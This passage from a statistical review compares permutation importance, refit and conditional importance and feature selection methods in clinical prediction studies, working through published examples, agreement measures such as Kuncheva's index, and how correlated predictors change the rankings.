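One of Breiman's first examples shows how far permutation importance and feature selection can differ. In a diabetes data set whose variables he identifies only by number, variable 2 had the highest permutation importance and variable 8 the second highest. A forest fitted to variable 2 alone misclassified 29.7% of patients. Adding variable 8 reduced this only to 29.4%, but adding variable 6 instead, which had ranked third, reduced it to 26.4%. Variable 8 added little because it carried some of the same information as variable 2, although the full forest relied on both.

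Fisher and colleagues call the refit measure "algorithm reliance" because it compares two models rather than measuring how much either one relies on the predictor. It is also slow, since a model with 61 predictors needs 61 refits. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) reduces the computation by building one large ensemble from many small models, each fitted to a random subset of patients and predictors. The small models without creatinine, for example, can replace a refit that leaves it out.

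Conditional importance keeps the original model and changes the shuffling:

conditional importance of *j* = error with *j* shuffled only among patients with similar values of the other predictors − error with *j* intact

Strobl and colleagues use the forest to group similar patients. For each tree, they divide the patients into cells at the values where the tree splits the other predictors, then shuffle *j* only within each cell. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) describes another method, in which researchers predict creatinine from the other predictors, shuffle the prediction errors among patients, and add them back to the predicted values. Each patient then has a creatinine value that fits the rest of the record, which avoids most of the unrealistic patients that ordinary shuffling creates.

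Shuffling a predictor only among patients who are alike on the other predictors measures how much the fitted model depends on what that predictor adds to the others. Strobl and colleagues give the example of hospitals with high rates of complications after surgery, which also have high death rates. In the study they cite, the correlation disappeared once the researchers took the severity of illness into account, because some hospitals treat sicker patients. If a model used the complication rate as a stand-in for severity, ordinary shuffling would give the rate a positive score, but shuffling it only among equally ill patients would give it a score near zero.

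Refit and conditional importance are both meant to measure the information a predictor adds to the others, and Ewald and colleagues consider it unclear which is better in practice. Refit importance needs a new model of the outcome for each predictor. Conditional importance needs a model of each predictor from the others, which can often be simpler. Analysts using conditional importance must also choose which other predictors to hold constant, and papers should report that choice. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, control it with an adjustable threshold, and changing the threshold moves the score towards or away from ordinary permutation importance. Two papers could therefore rank the same forest's predictors differently even if both report "conditional importance".

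### When selection and permutation importance share a pipeline

Comparing feature selection with permutation importance makes most sense when both methods start from the same full list of candidate variables and neither uses the other's results, but many clinical studies do not meet these conditions.

In some studies, permutation importance is the selection method. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning based prediction of recurrence after curative resection for rectal cancer*, studied 961 patients, 127 of whom had a recurrence. Surgeons first chose 16 of the 43 variables in the database. The researchers then fitted four types of model, averaged each variable's permutation importance over the four, and kept the top eight. They refitted the models to those eight variables and ranked the variables again by permutation importance. Tumour stage came first in three of the four models.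 This is clinically plausible, but both steps used the same kind of score, so the final ranking cannot confirm the selection.

The paper does allow a rough comparison with a filter, because it also tests each variable separately against recurrence. Eight of the 16 variables had p-values below 0.05. Six of those eight were also among the eight chosen by permutation importance, which gives a Jaccard index of 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. The disagreements are quite striking:

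| Variable | p-value on its own | Kept by permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.56 | yes |
| Chemoradiotherapy | 0.44 | yes |
| Carcinoembryonic antigen (a tumour marker) before treatment | 0.001 | no |
| Cancer cells in lymph or blood vessels | < 0.0001 | no |

Cancer cells were present in the vessels of 54% of patients with a recurrence and 29% of the others. This variable may have added little to the models because they already included lymph node stage, which probably carries much of the same information. The score for sex is harder to explain. Sex could matter in combination with other variables, or the score could be partly noise. Jeon and colleagues point out that a man's narrower pelvis makes the surgery harder, and they cite other studies that found more recurrences in men. In their own patients, though, the difference was small: 65% of those with a recurrence were men,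 against 62% of the rest.

Other studies select variables first and then measure permutation importance. Watanabe and colleagues began with 42 variables in the atrial fibrillation registry. They used a wrapper called sequential forward floating selection, which is forward selection that can drop predictors it added earlier. They then fitted a random forest to the selected predictors and measured permutation importance as the drop in AUC on test patients. Held-out data and the AUC are sensible choices for such rare outcomes.

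However, a predictor that the wrapper discards never gets a permutation score. For blood clots, Watanabe and colleagues also ran a stepwise logistic regression, which selected the type of atrial fibrillation and the use of beta-blockers and calcium channel blockers. They report that the random forest did not pick these up. If the wrapper had wrongly discarded beta-blockers, the permutation ranking could not have shown the error. A high score for a predictor that was kept also does not show that it was a better choice than the ones dropped. If two predictors carry the same information and the wrapper drops one, the refitted model can get that information only from the other, whose score will usually rise.

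There can be good reasons to select variables first. Zou, Xenakis and colleagues (2025), in *A deep learning feature importance test framework for integrating informative high-dimensional biomarkers*, deal with data that can have far more biomarkers than patients. A model fitted to all the biomarkers may learn so little that a permutation test misses the important ones, so Zou and colleagues first screen them, for example by correlation with the outcome, and test only those that pass. This is reasonable for finding biomarkers, but the resulting list reflects both methods, so it isn't evidence that they agree. The case for screening first is much weaker with 42 variables and 7,406 patients.

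### Importance in a model that predicts poorly

A model that predicts no better than chance has no performance to lose, so shuffling its predictors reveals nothing about the disease. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* guide warns that a predictor with low importance in a bad model could be very important in a good one, and advises checking performance on held-out data first. La Cava and colleagues found that permutation importance matched clinical knowledge only when the model predicted well. For acid reflux, they expected body mass index to be the most important predictor, but glucose, ethnicity, triglycerides and the anion gap (a measure of acid balance in the blood) scored higher in their random forest.

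They suggest that relatively poor performance explains the odd ranking for reflux. This is not entirely convincing, because one year before diagnosis their best model had the same median AUC, 0.85, for reflux as for Alzheimer's disease, whose ranking they found easier to interpret. Agreement with clinical expectations is also a weak test, because any real but unexpected predictor counts as an error.

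Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, argue that whether a poorly performing model's importance ranking can be trusted depends more on why it performs poorly than on its AUC. They ranked the predictors by importance in a full data set, made the model worse by removing either patients or predictors, and checked whether the ranking changed. In simulated data with 20 unrelated predictors, the remaining predictors kept their order when others were removed, even when the AUC fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. Removing patients disrupted the order, especially once the AUC fell below about 0.8.

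The results were less clear in six real medical data sets, where removing predictors did less damage in three and more in the other three. Only two of the differences were statistically significant, and they were in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues used Gini importance, which adds up how much each predictor improves the splits in the trees during training, so their results may not carry over fully to permutation importance. The basic idea still makes sense. A model that performs poorly because nobody measured the main causes of the outcome can still have learned correctly how the measured predictors compare, whereas a model trained on too few patients lacks the data to learn this.

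Watanabe and colleagues' forest for blood clots had an AUC of only 0.66. Its permutation ranking included three factors they call new: total cholesterol, height and liver enzymes. Only 126 patients in the registry had a clot, so a 20% test set would contain about 25 of them, and each would account for 4% of the pairs used to calculate the AUC. A few unusual patients could therefore move a predictor several places in the ranking. This shortage of events is closer to the conditions under which Lee and colleagues found rankings unreliable, so the three new factors need confirmation in other patients before anyone treats them as risk factors. The low scores call for just as much caution, because a larger registry might have shown that some of those predictors were useful.

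## How closely the methods agree on the same clinical data

Two methods agree when they give similar results on the same patients. Studies usually summarise agreement in one number, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion. In one intensive care data set discussed below, the lists from two selection methods score 0.70 on a common measure of overlap, but only 0.29 after a correction for chance.

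### Measures of agreement

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings of *n* predictors:

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average if they are unrelated. Kendall's rank correlation looks at pairs of predictors instead:

Kendall correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

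Suppose three methods rank five predictors of kidney injury:

| Predictor | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Urine output | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Age | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Urea nitrogen | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Blood pressure | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Methods A and B differ by two swaps between neighbours, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.8 and a Kendall correlation of 0.6. A 0.8 in one paper and a 0.6 in another can therefore describe the same amount of agreement if the papers use different coefficients. Method C keeps A's order except that it moves blood pressure from last place to first. Its Kendall correlation with A is 0.2, but its Spearman correlation is 0 because Spearman squares the differences in rank, which gives one large move more weight.

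Both correlations treat a swap between 49th and 50th place like a swap between first and second. Clinicians mostly read the top of a list, so many studies instead count how many predictors two top-ten lists share, or calculate the Jaccard index. Neither figure allows for luck. Two random top-10 lists from 50 predictors share 10 × 10 ÷ 50 = 2 on average. An index that Ludmila Kuncheva proposed in 2007 subtracts this:

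corrected index = (number shared − number expected by chance) ÷ (length of the lists − number expected by chance)

If the two lists share six predictors, the corrected index is (6 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 0.5, and the Jaccard index is 6 ÷ 14 = 0.43. With only 15 candidates, the Jaccard index would still be 0.43, but random lists would share 6.7 predictors on average, so the corrected index would be −0.2, slightly worse than chance.

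Kuncheva's index assumes lists of equal length. If one method keeps 9 predictors and another keeps 17, the number they would be expected to share by chance is 9 × 17 divided by the number of candidates, and the most they can share is 9. Where the lengths differ, the corrected figures below extend the index by using this expected overlap and this maximum.

A measure's name does not always match its formula. *An effective multi-step feature selection framework for clinical outcome prediction*, a 2025 study of intensive care records, attributes its "consistency index" to Kuncheva but gives the formula for the Jaccard index, which, unlike Kuncheva's, does not correct for chance.

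### Permutation importance against other rankings

In 2022, Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues, in *Explaining patient-level prediction models using permutation feature importance and SHAP*, compared three rankings of the same model. They used the records of 289,082 Dutch patients aged 60 or over who had visited a general practitioner. The outcome was death within 90 days, which happened to 5,623 of them (1.9%). LASSO selected 50 predictors, and a model refitted to those 50 had an AUC of 0.78. The researchers then ranked the 50 by the size of their coefficients, by permutation importance and by SHAP:

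| Rank | Coefficient | Permutation importance | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infective corneal ulcer | Infective corneal ulcer | Vascular disorder of the pelvis |
| 2 | Vascular disorder of the pelvis | Vascular disorder of the pelvis | Infective corneal ulcer |
| 3 | Affective psychosis | Antibiotics and similar drugs for the skin | Affective psychosis |
| 4 | Hypertensive disorder | Temozolomide (a cancer drug) | Goserelin (a hormone treatment for cancer) |
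| 5 | Tumour in the chest | Tumour in the chest | Calcium channel blockers that act on the heart |

The three top-five lists contain nine different predictors. The coefficient list shares three predictors with each of the other lists, while the permutation importance and SHAP lists share two. Random top-five lists from 50 predictors would share 0.5 on average, so the index corrected for chance is 0.56 for three shared predictors and 0.33 for two. Agreement is clearly better than chance, but some predictors ranked very differently across methods. Goserelin was 4th by SHAP, 27th by permutation importance and 45th by coefficient.

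Markus and colleagues find some disagreement unsurprising, because only permutation importance measures performance. That can't explain the result for goserelin, whose largest gap is between its coefficient and its SHAP score, neither of which measures performance. In a linear model, a predictor's average SHAP score depends on both its coefficient and how many patients have it, so a fairly common treatment with a modest coefficient can rank high by SHAP.

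All three methods rank an infection of the eye as a leading predictor of death, which is the most surprising result. Markus and colleagues warn readers not to interpret these predictors as risk factors. The three rankings describe the same fitted model, so if that model gave a large coefficient to a rare diagnosis because a few patients who had it happened to die, all three methods could rank the diagnosis highly.

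Two design choices probably added noise. Markus and colleagues measured permutation importance as lost accuracy, which is a poor measure when only 1.9% of patients have the outcome. To save computing time, they also calculated SHAP on random samples of 1,000 patients, which contain few patients with any rare diagnosis. A later article, *Challenges of Estimating Global Feature Importance in Real-World Health Care Data* (2023), also found that importance methods disagreed in health records and called for guidance on how to handle the disagreement.

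LASSO had already chosen the 50 predictors, so this comparison doesn't show whether permutation importance would have chosen the same 50. Cho, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models*, come closer to testing selection against permutation importance, although their data describe 90,366 clinical trials instead of patients. As a filter, they calculated each variable's Spearman correlation with trial duration. They then fitted several models to predict duration and shuffled each variable in held-out trials.

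The two methods agreed on the strongest variables. Whether a trial concerned cancer correlated strongly with its duration and had the highest permutation importance in every model. An academic sponsor also scored high on both. Other variables among the ten most strongly correlated with duration had lower permutation importance. Cho and colleagues suggest that these overlapped with other variables, or applied to so few trials that shuffling them made little difference.

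The models produced similar permutation rankings even though their performance differed somewhat, so most of the disagreement seems to come from the type of score rather than the type of model. However, the side-by-side comparison starts with the ten variables most strongly correlated with the outcome, so it can show variables that rank lower by permutation importance, but not weakly correlated ones that rank higher.

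The closest equivalent in patients is the rectal cancer study by Jeon and colleagues, in which the lists from single-variable tests and permutation importance shared six of their eight variables, a Jaccard index of 0.6. Two random lists of eight from the 16 variables would share four on average, so the index corrected for chance is 0.5.

The lowest figure comes from Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*. They merged clinical records with a lifestyle survey to get 353,680 records, fitted a combination of three tree-based models and ranked 12 predictors of diabetes. The Spearman correlation between SHAP and permutation importance was −0.46. They also used LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model to small variations on that patient's data. These are some of the ranks:

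| Predictor | SHAP | Permutation importance | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure (survey) | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| Eating vegetables | 10 | 2 | 11 |
| Heart disease | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Smoking | 8 | 7 | 7 |

The correlation of −0.46 is only weak evidence that the two methods tend to rank predictors in opposite orders. It is not statistically significant (p = 0.14), since with 12 predictors it would have to be beyond ±0.58. High blood pressure, vegetables and heart disease account for nearly two-thirds of the sum of squared rank differences.

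In the merged data, about 72% of the records contain the same median value for blood sugar because the survey did not measure it, and shuffling a column of mostly identical values changes little. Blood pressure also appears twice, once from each source. The disagreement may therefore come more from how the researchers combined the data than from a general difference between SHAP and permutation importance.

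Some of the article's figures also conflict. Its introduction gives 0.1086 as the highest correlation between any two methods, but its results table gives 0.24 for SHAP and LIME. The table also lists a p-value of 0.74 for that correlation and 0.35 for a smaller correlation of 0.15, although with the same 12 predictors the larger correlation should have the smaller p-value. The correlation of −0.46 is consistent with its p-value. Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan describe the finding as preliminary.

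### Selection methods against one another

Studies that compare selection methods with each other tend to be larger and more systematic, but the most detailed one is eight years old. *Feature Ranking in Predictive Models for Hospital-Acquired Acute Kidney Injury* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) ranked 1,917 variables from 76,957 hospital stays. All the patients had normal creatinine on the day of admission, and creatinine was not a candidate predictor.

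Wu and colleagues used six filters and two embedded methods: a random forest and gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. For each of three stages of severity, they ran every method on 100 resamples of the data, combined the results into one ranking per method and compared each method's top 50 variables.

Similarity between pairs of methods ranged from 0.12 to 0.79. These scores match the Jaccard index for lists of 50 variables, where 0.12 means 11 shared variables and 0.79 means 44. The average over all 28 pairs was 0.36 for the mildest stage, 0.39 for the middle stage and 0.31 for the most severe stage, which had only 185 cases. A typical pair therefore shared about half of its top 50 variables.

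The methods differed even on the most important variable. For the mildest stage, the eight methods ranked six different variables first: age, pulse, white blood cell count, the antibiotic tazobactam, a fast-acting insulin, and benzoic acid (a common preservative).

The highest similarity, 0.79, was between the Laplacian score and a clustering method. Both are filters that rank variables by patterns among the predictors without using the outcome, so their agreement is not evidence about what predicts kidney injury. The Laplacian score was also the most stable method when the sample changed, but its top 50 variables predicted rather poorly. Among methods that do use the outcome, the random forest and gradient boosting shared 31 to 36 of their top 50 variables, depending on the stage.

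These differences between lists had little effect on prediction for the two milder stages. Accuracy rose quickly and levelled off at around 50 variables, and the methods reached similar AUCs at 200. For the most severe stage, AUCs still varied widely between methods at 200 variables.

Studies with even more candidate variables report much the same contrast. *Comparison of Variable Selection Methods for Time-to-Event Data in High-Dimensional Settings* used simulations and one real data set to compare methods for choosing genes that predict survival. The selected genes varied greatly, but prediction was good in most scenarios. Random survival forests shared few genes with the other methods and also selected too many false positives, so their selections were probably less accurate as well as different.

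*Evaluation of the dependence of radiomic features on the machine learning model* (Demircioğlu, 2022) tested eight feature selection methods with eight types of model on 14 public radiomics data sets. In radiomics, software extracts hundreds of measurements from medical scans. The data sets had 51 to 768 patients each, and most had more measurements than patients. Demircioğlu compared the best combination of method and model in each data set with the other 63. The difference in AUC was not statistically significant in 508 of these 882 comparisons.

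The measurements in the best model had an average similarity of only 0.19 to those in models that performed about as well, ranging from 0.02 to 0.42 across data sets. Demircioğlu calculated similarity as the correlation between two models' lists, with each measurement marked as included or not. For lists of equal length, this correlation equals Kuncheva's index, so the 0.19 already accounts for overlap expected by chance.

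Differences in list length may explain part of the low similarity, since the models could use anywhere from 1 to 64 measurements. If one model uses four of 1,000 measurements and another uses the same four plus 60 more, their similarity is only 0.24, although a reader could reasonably say the models fully agree about the four.

Demircioğlu also matched each selected measurement with the most strongly correlated one in the other model. The average correlation was 0.71, so different lists often contained close substitutes. This figure is somewhat inflated, because each measurement is paired with its best match out of as many as 64, and with so many correlated measurements in the data, even random lists would contain some good matches. Still, it suggests that comparing names alone exaggerates how much the models differ in the information they use.

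The methods agreed more where prediction was easier. The average correlation between matched measurements was 0.92 in a prostate cancer data set with a best AUC of 0.98, and 0.40 in a breast cancer data set with a best AUC of 0.64.

When there are few candidate variables, two methods often have little room to disagree. Xie, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *AutoScore*, predicted deaths in hospital among 44,918 intensive care admissions from 24 variables. Stepwise regression (a wrapper) kept 22 of them and LASSO kept 17. Their own tool, also called AutoScore, builds simple risk scores. It ranks variables by how much each improves the splits in a random forest's trees, and they used the top nine.

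Xie and colleagues write that AutoScore's variables "mostly coincided" with those of the other methods. All nine were in the stepwise list, but that list left out only sex and sodium. Stepwise regression and LASSO shared 16 variables, a Jaccard index of 0.70, but random lists of the same lengths would share 15.6 on average. The overlap between LASSO and AutoScore is more informative, with eight shared variables compared with 6.4 expected by chance.

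The ninth was blood urea nitrogen. LASSO dropped it, but it can add up to 23 points to AutoScore's final risk score, almost as many as age. The two models had nearly the same AUC (0.772 for LASSO and 0.780 for AutoScore), but a clinician who used their lists to decide which blood tests matter would reach opposite conclusions about urea nitrogen.

*From risk factors to molecular targets*, a 2026 study of diabetic eye disease, describes the variables selected by a random forest, LASSO and stepwise regression as "generally consistent". Such a description is hard to interpret without knowing how many variables each method kept and how many it could choose from.

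The 2025 multi-step framework examined how long a list of predictors has to be before methods agree on it, a question the older studies mostly left open. It used two sets of intensive care patients, with 48,780 stays for predicting kidney injury and 29,197 for predicting death. It ranked the predictors with three types of gradient boosting, once by each model's built-in score and once by SHAP. It then measured the overlap among the six rankings for lists of increasing length.

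Accuracy levelled off with fewer predictors than agreement did. Overlap fluctuated noticeably at the top of the rankings. For example, one model's built-in score ranked the haematocrit test (the share of red cells in the blood) first, far higher than the other methods did. The researchers therefore kept enough predictors for accuracy, agreement and stability all to level off, 35 for kidney injury and 79 for death. They then checked the 79 against the medical literature and cut them to 54.

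A paper that reports only the ten predictors needed for good accuracy may be reporting the part of the ranking where methods still disagree. However, agreement improves with longer lists partly because the overlap measure does not correct for chance. Only 52 predictors of kidney injury had passed an initial filter, so two random lists of 35 would share 67% of their entries on average, and two lists of all 52 would match completely.

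### Studies with close agreement

Some recent studies report much better agreement. Fernández Alba, Carral San Laureano and colleagues compared models that predict whether a thyroid lump is cancerous in *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning for thyroid nodule malignancy* (November 2026). They trained the models on 432 patients from before 2019 and tested them on 429 later ones. Every model used the same 12 clinical predictors, taken from an earlier validated model.

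Logistic regression, a random forest and gradient boosting had almost identical AUCs, between 0.838 and 0.844. They also had the same six leading predictors, starting with microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits), low echo on ultrasound, and age. The Spearman correlation between the regression coefficients and the SHAP ranking was 0.71 for the forest and 0.77 for boosting. Using SHAP for the regression too raised its correlation with boosting to 0.88 but slightly lowered its correlation with the forest, to 0.69.

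Most of this agreement seems to be among the top predictors. The published table gives the same order for the first six in the regression and the forest. The models contain 14 terms, because age and thyroid hormone status take two each. If the first six of these terms match exactly, an overall correlation of 0.71 implies a correlation of about −0.6 among the other eight. This may matter little in practice, since the weakest predictors can have nearly equal scores and change places easily. Still, two methods can have a high overall correlation and disagree about the lower half of the list.

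The thyroid study used neither new feature selection nor permutation importance, so it is only indirect evidence that the two agree. *Development and Interpretation of a Clinicopathological-Based Model*, a colorectal cancer study, compares selection methods. Its researchers first checked that the 23 candidate variables were not strongly correlated. LASSO then selected nine variables and a random forest selected 11. Together they selected 12 different variables, so eight were on both lists, compared with 4.3 expected by chance. The corrected index is 0.79, which is unusually high for two such different methods.

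Two methods can also choose the same variables but rank them differently. *Developing clinical prognostic models to predict graft survival after renal transplantation* lists the top seven predictors from six models of how long a transplanted kidney survives. Cox regression, the standard regression for time until an event, shared six of its seven predictors with a random survival forest and six with gradient boosting. The LASSO and elastic net versions of the Cox model ranked the predictors in the same order as the ordinary version.

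Blood urea nitrogen ranked sixth in Cox regression and first in both tree-based models. Among the six predictors that Cox regression and the forest share, the rank correlation is 0.31. For Cox regression and boosting, it is 0.09. Someone deciding which variables to collect could treat the lists as nearly interchangeable, but the top-ranked predictor depends on the model.

### When agreement is high and when it is low

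The studies by Markus, Jeon, Wu and Xie and their colleagues, together with the colorectal cancer study, give enough detail to put some of their comparisons on one scale:

| Methods and outcome | Candidates | Shared | Expected by chance | Jaccard index | Corrected index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance and SHAP: death within 90 days (top 5 each) | 50 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Permutation importance and coefficients: death within 90 days (top 5 each) | 50 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
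| Permutation importance and single-variable tests: rectal cancer recurrence (8 each) | 16 | 6 | 4.0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Random forest and gradient boosting: mildest kidney injury (top 50 each) | 1,917 | 31 | 1.3 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Stepwise regression (22) and LASSO (17): death in hospital | 24 | 16 | 15.6 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| LASSO (17) and random forest ranking (9): death in hospital | 24 | 8 | 6.4 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
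| LASSO (9) and random forest (11): colorectal cancer subtype | 23 | 8 | 4.3 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The correction changes the order of the comparisons. Stepwise regression and LASSO have the highest Jaccard index but the lowest corrected index. The low corrected index is not strong evidence of disagreement, because one more shared variable would have raised it from 0.29 to 1. When two methods keep most of the candidate variables, their overlap is very little evidence of agreement or disagreement.

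Chance is also a low standard for the kidney injury data. Most of the 1,917 variables are individual drugs, diagnoses and past illnesses, and many probably apply to very few patients. Any sensible method would rank these rare variables low, so two methods' lists can easily overlap more than random lists would, even if they share few variables that would interest a doctor.

Agreement was highest where researchers started with one or two dozen clinically chosen predictors, a few of which were strong, as in the thyroid and colorectal studies. It was lowest in the radiomics data, which had hundreds of correlated measurements and few patients. A large sample alone did not produce agreement in the study by Markus and colleagues, which had 289,082 patients but only 5,623 deaths and many rare diagnoses. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences affects agreement most,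 although Demircioğlu found that better prediction was linked to more similar selections across 14 data sets analysed with the same procedure.

Much less evidence compares selection methods with permutation importance than the number of studies suggests. Only the trial-duration and rectal cancer studies allow a comparison between a filter and permutation importance. Markus and colleagues compared permutation importance with coefficients only after LASSO had chosen the predictors. None of these studies compares permutation importance with a wrapper that started from the same full list of predictors.

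Even comparisons among selection methods are fairly rare in clinical research. *Automatic Variable Selection Algorithms in Prognostic Factor Research in Neck Pain* (2023) names only three earlier sets of patients: 803 in diabetes research, 6,564 in research on kidney injury in children, and 269,999 general hospital patients. That count omits Wu and colleagues but is close to correct. The diabetes comparison appears to be *A tutorial on variable selection for clinical prediction models* (2016), which applied p-values, filters and wrappers to 55 variables in women with prediabetes.

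The comparisons in the other two groups mostly covered list length and accuracy. Tree-based methods gave the shortest lists for the general hospital patients, while stepwise regression did for the much smaller group of children. These results don't show whether the methods agree, because two lists can have the same length and support equally accurate models without sharing any variables. The simulation planned by Hoessly and colleagues would be the first of these studies to compare permutation importance with all three families of selection methods.

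## Why correlated predictors produce different rankings

Correlated predictors can make methods disagree even with unlimited data and a perfect model. Suppose that Y is a continuous measure of kidney damage and that the candidate predictors are creatinine (C), urea (U) and age (A), each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Creatinine and urea have a correlation of 0.9, and age is unrelated to either. The outcome follows this equation:

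Y = C + 0.8 × A + noise with a variance of 1

Urea has no effect of its own and only tracks creatinine.

### Three correct scores in three different orders

A filter might score each predictor by its correlation with the outcome, Y. The variance of Y is 1 + 0.64 + 1 = 2.64, so its standard deviation is 1.625. Creatinine's correlation with Y is 1 ÷ 1.625 = 0.62, urea's is 0.9 ÷ 1.625 = 0.55, and age's is 0.8 ÷ 1.625 = 0.49.

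If the model is the true equation and the measure is squared error, the earlier formula for linear regression gives a permutation importance of 2 × 1² = 2.00 for creatinine and 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 for age. Urea gets 0 because it is not in the equation.

Refit importance depends on how well the remaining predictors can replace the one removed. No other predictor can replace age, so removing it raises the error by 0.8² = 0.64. Urea explains 0.9² = 81% of the variation in creatinine, so removing creatinine raises the error by only 0.19. Removing urea does not raise the error.

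| Predictor | Correlation with outcome | Permutation importance | Refit importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 0.62 | 2.00 | 0.19 |
| Urea | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 0.49 | 1.28 | 0.64 |

The filter ranks age last, while refit importance ranks it first. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.5, slightly lower than the −0.46 that Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan found between SHAP and permutation importance in diabetes data. A negative correlation between two rankings therefore does not prove that either contains a mistake.

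Feature selection and permutation importance disagree most clearly about urea. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) uses a similar case to show that permutation importance can be zero for a predictor associated with the outcome.

Forward selection picks creatinine first and then age. With no predictors, the error is 2.64. Creatinine alone lowers it to 1.64, urea alone to 1.83, and age alone to 2.00. Once creatinine is in the model, adding age lowers the error to 1.00, while adding urea leaves it at 1.64. A filter that keeps the two predictors that do best on their own would choose creatinine and urea, and its model would have an error of 1.64 instead of 1.00.

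Creatinine's refit importance rises from 0.19 to 1.00 when urea is removed from the candidate predictors, although the patients and their creatinine values are the same. Two studies of the same disease can therefore report very different refit scores for creatinine only because one also recorded urea.

### Substitution makes correlated predictors look weaker

Real models rarely match the true equation. A model might weight the two blood tests equally and predict 0.5 × C + 0.5 × U + 0.8 × A. Its error is 1.05, barely worse than the true equation's 1.00. But creatinine's permutation importance falls from 2.00 to 0.55 and urea's rises from 0 to 0.45, so age now ranks first, with its importance unchanged at 1.28. Shuffling one blood test removes little information because the other still carries most of it. A model fitted to a different sample could weight the two tests differently, which is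 one reason rankings can flip on retraining.

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, work out the size of this effect. Take *p* predictors that each have a correlation of *r* with the outcome and *c* with one another. If all the variables are normally distributed with a variance of 1, then:

permutation importance of each = 2 × [r ÷ (1 − c + p × c)]²

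Suppose two predictors each have a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome. Each scores 0.98 if they are uncorrelated with each other, but 0.27 if the correlation between them is 0.9. With five such predictors, all correlated with each other at 0.9, each scores 0.05. An independent predictor whose correlation with the outcome is 0.2 scores 0.08 and outranks all five. Recording several measures of kidney function can therefore push every one of them down the ranking. Gregorutti and colleagues also fitted random forests to simulated data, and the average scores followed the formula closely.

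The formula also explains why recursive feature elimination can disagree with the permutation ranking it starts from. Gregorutti and colleagues give an example with two highly correlated strong predictors, four independent and slightly weaker ones, and some noise. At first, the two correlated predictors score 0.27 each and the four independent ones score 0.72 each. When the procedure eliminates one of the correlated pair, the other's score rises to 0.98 and it ranks first in the final order. In a single ranking of the full model, the better of the two ranks fifth.

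Recomputing the importance scores after each removal can matter a great deal when only a few predictors are kept. Gregorutti and colleagues tested this on a simulated task with 200 predictors, of which six were informative and only weakly correlated. Their two-predictor models misclassified 23% of new cases with the initial ranking and 4% when the ranking was recomputed after each removal.

Correlation doesn't always lower importance. Suppose an outcome with a variance of 1 depends on pulse pressure, the difference between systolic and diastolic blood pressure. Suppose also that the two pressures have a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients of 2 and −2. Each has a correlation of only 0.2 with the outcome, in opposite directions, so a filter would rank both low. But together they explain 80% of the outcome's variance, and each has a refit importance of 0.76. Neither can replace the other because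 the prediction depends on the difference between them. Permutation importance is 8 for each, eight times the outcome's total variance, because shuffling one pressure creates differences far larger than any patient has.

Kidney transplants are a clinical example of shared importance. In *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, Wies, Miltenberger and colleagues (2023) fitted a random forest for survival to about 60,000 US transplants. The donor kidney's quality score had the second-highest permutation importance of 29 variables, behind a score for the recipient's expected survival. But US allocation rules offer better kidneys to patients with a better prognosis, so the kidney's quality score partly reflects the recipient's age and health.

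Wies and colleagues predicted kidney quality from the other 28 variables, then refitted the forest using only the part of kidney quality they could not predict. The importance of kidney quality fell substantially, while that of the recipient's survival score, age and diabetes rose. In the original forest, kidney quality had provided some information about the recipients. It still ranked second after the refit, so its rank did not reflect the fall in its importance.

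This method depends on how well the researchers can predict kidney quality. A model that overfits leaves too small a remainder, which makes kidney quality look unimportant. A model that predicts poorly leaves information about the recipient in the remainder.

Pereira, Stroes and colleagues (2021), in *Covered Information Disentanglement*, argue that permutation importance underrates correlated blood proteins. They predicted the time to a heart attack from 50 proteins and adjusted each protein's permutation score for information it shared with the others. The adjusted ranking was closer than the unadjusted one to a ranking that scored each protein on its own, which they take as support for their argument. This is weak evidence, because the adjustment adds back shared information, which scoring each protein on its own already includes. Models built on the top proteins from the adjusted and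 unadjusted rankings also had almost the same error, 0.280 and 0.282.

### Extrapolation makes correlated predictors look stronger

Shuffling can also raise importance scores, because it creates records unlike those the model was trained on. In the creatinine and urea case, the two standardised values differ by more than 1.34 in only 0.3% of real patients, but in 34% of records after shuffling either one. In a more extreme example from Hooker and Mentch, a model includes both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling pregnancy produces records of pregnant men.

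The true equation from the worked case holds for any combination of values, including those in such records. A flexible model has learned only from real patients, so it has to extrapolate to these records. If its predictions for them are erratic, the error after shuffling rises, and the shuffled predictor looks more important than it is.

Hooker and Mentch tested this with ten simulated predictors, all uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In the true equation, predictors 1 to 5 had a coefficient of 1, and predictors 6 to 10 had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The noise was very small. They fitted random forests, neural networks with 20 hidden units, and linear regressions to data sets of 2,000 observations, and averaged the permutation ranks over repeated simulations.

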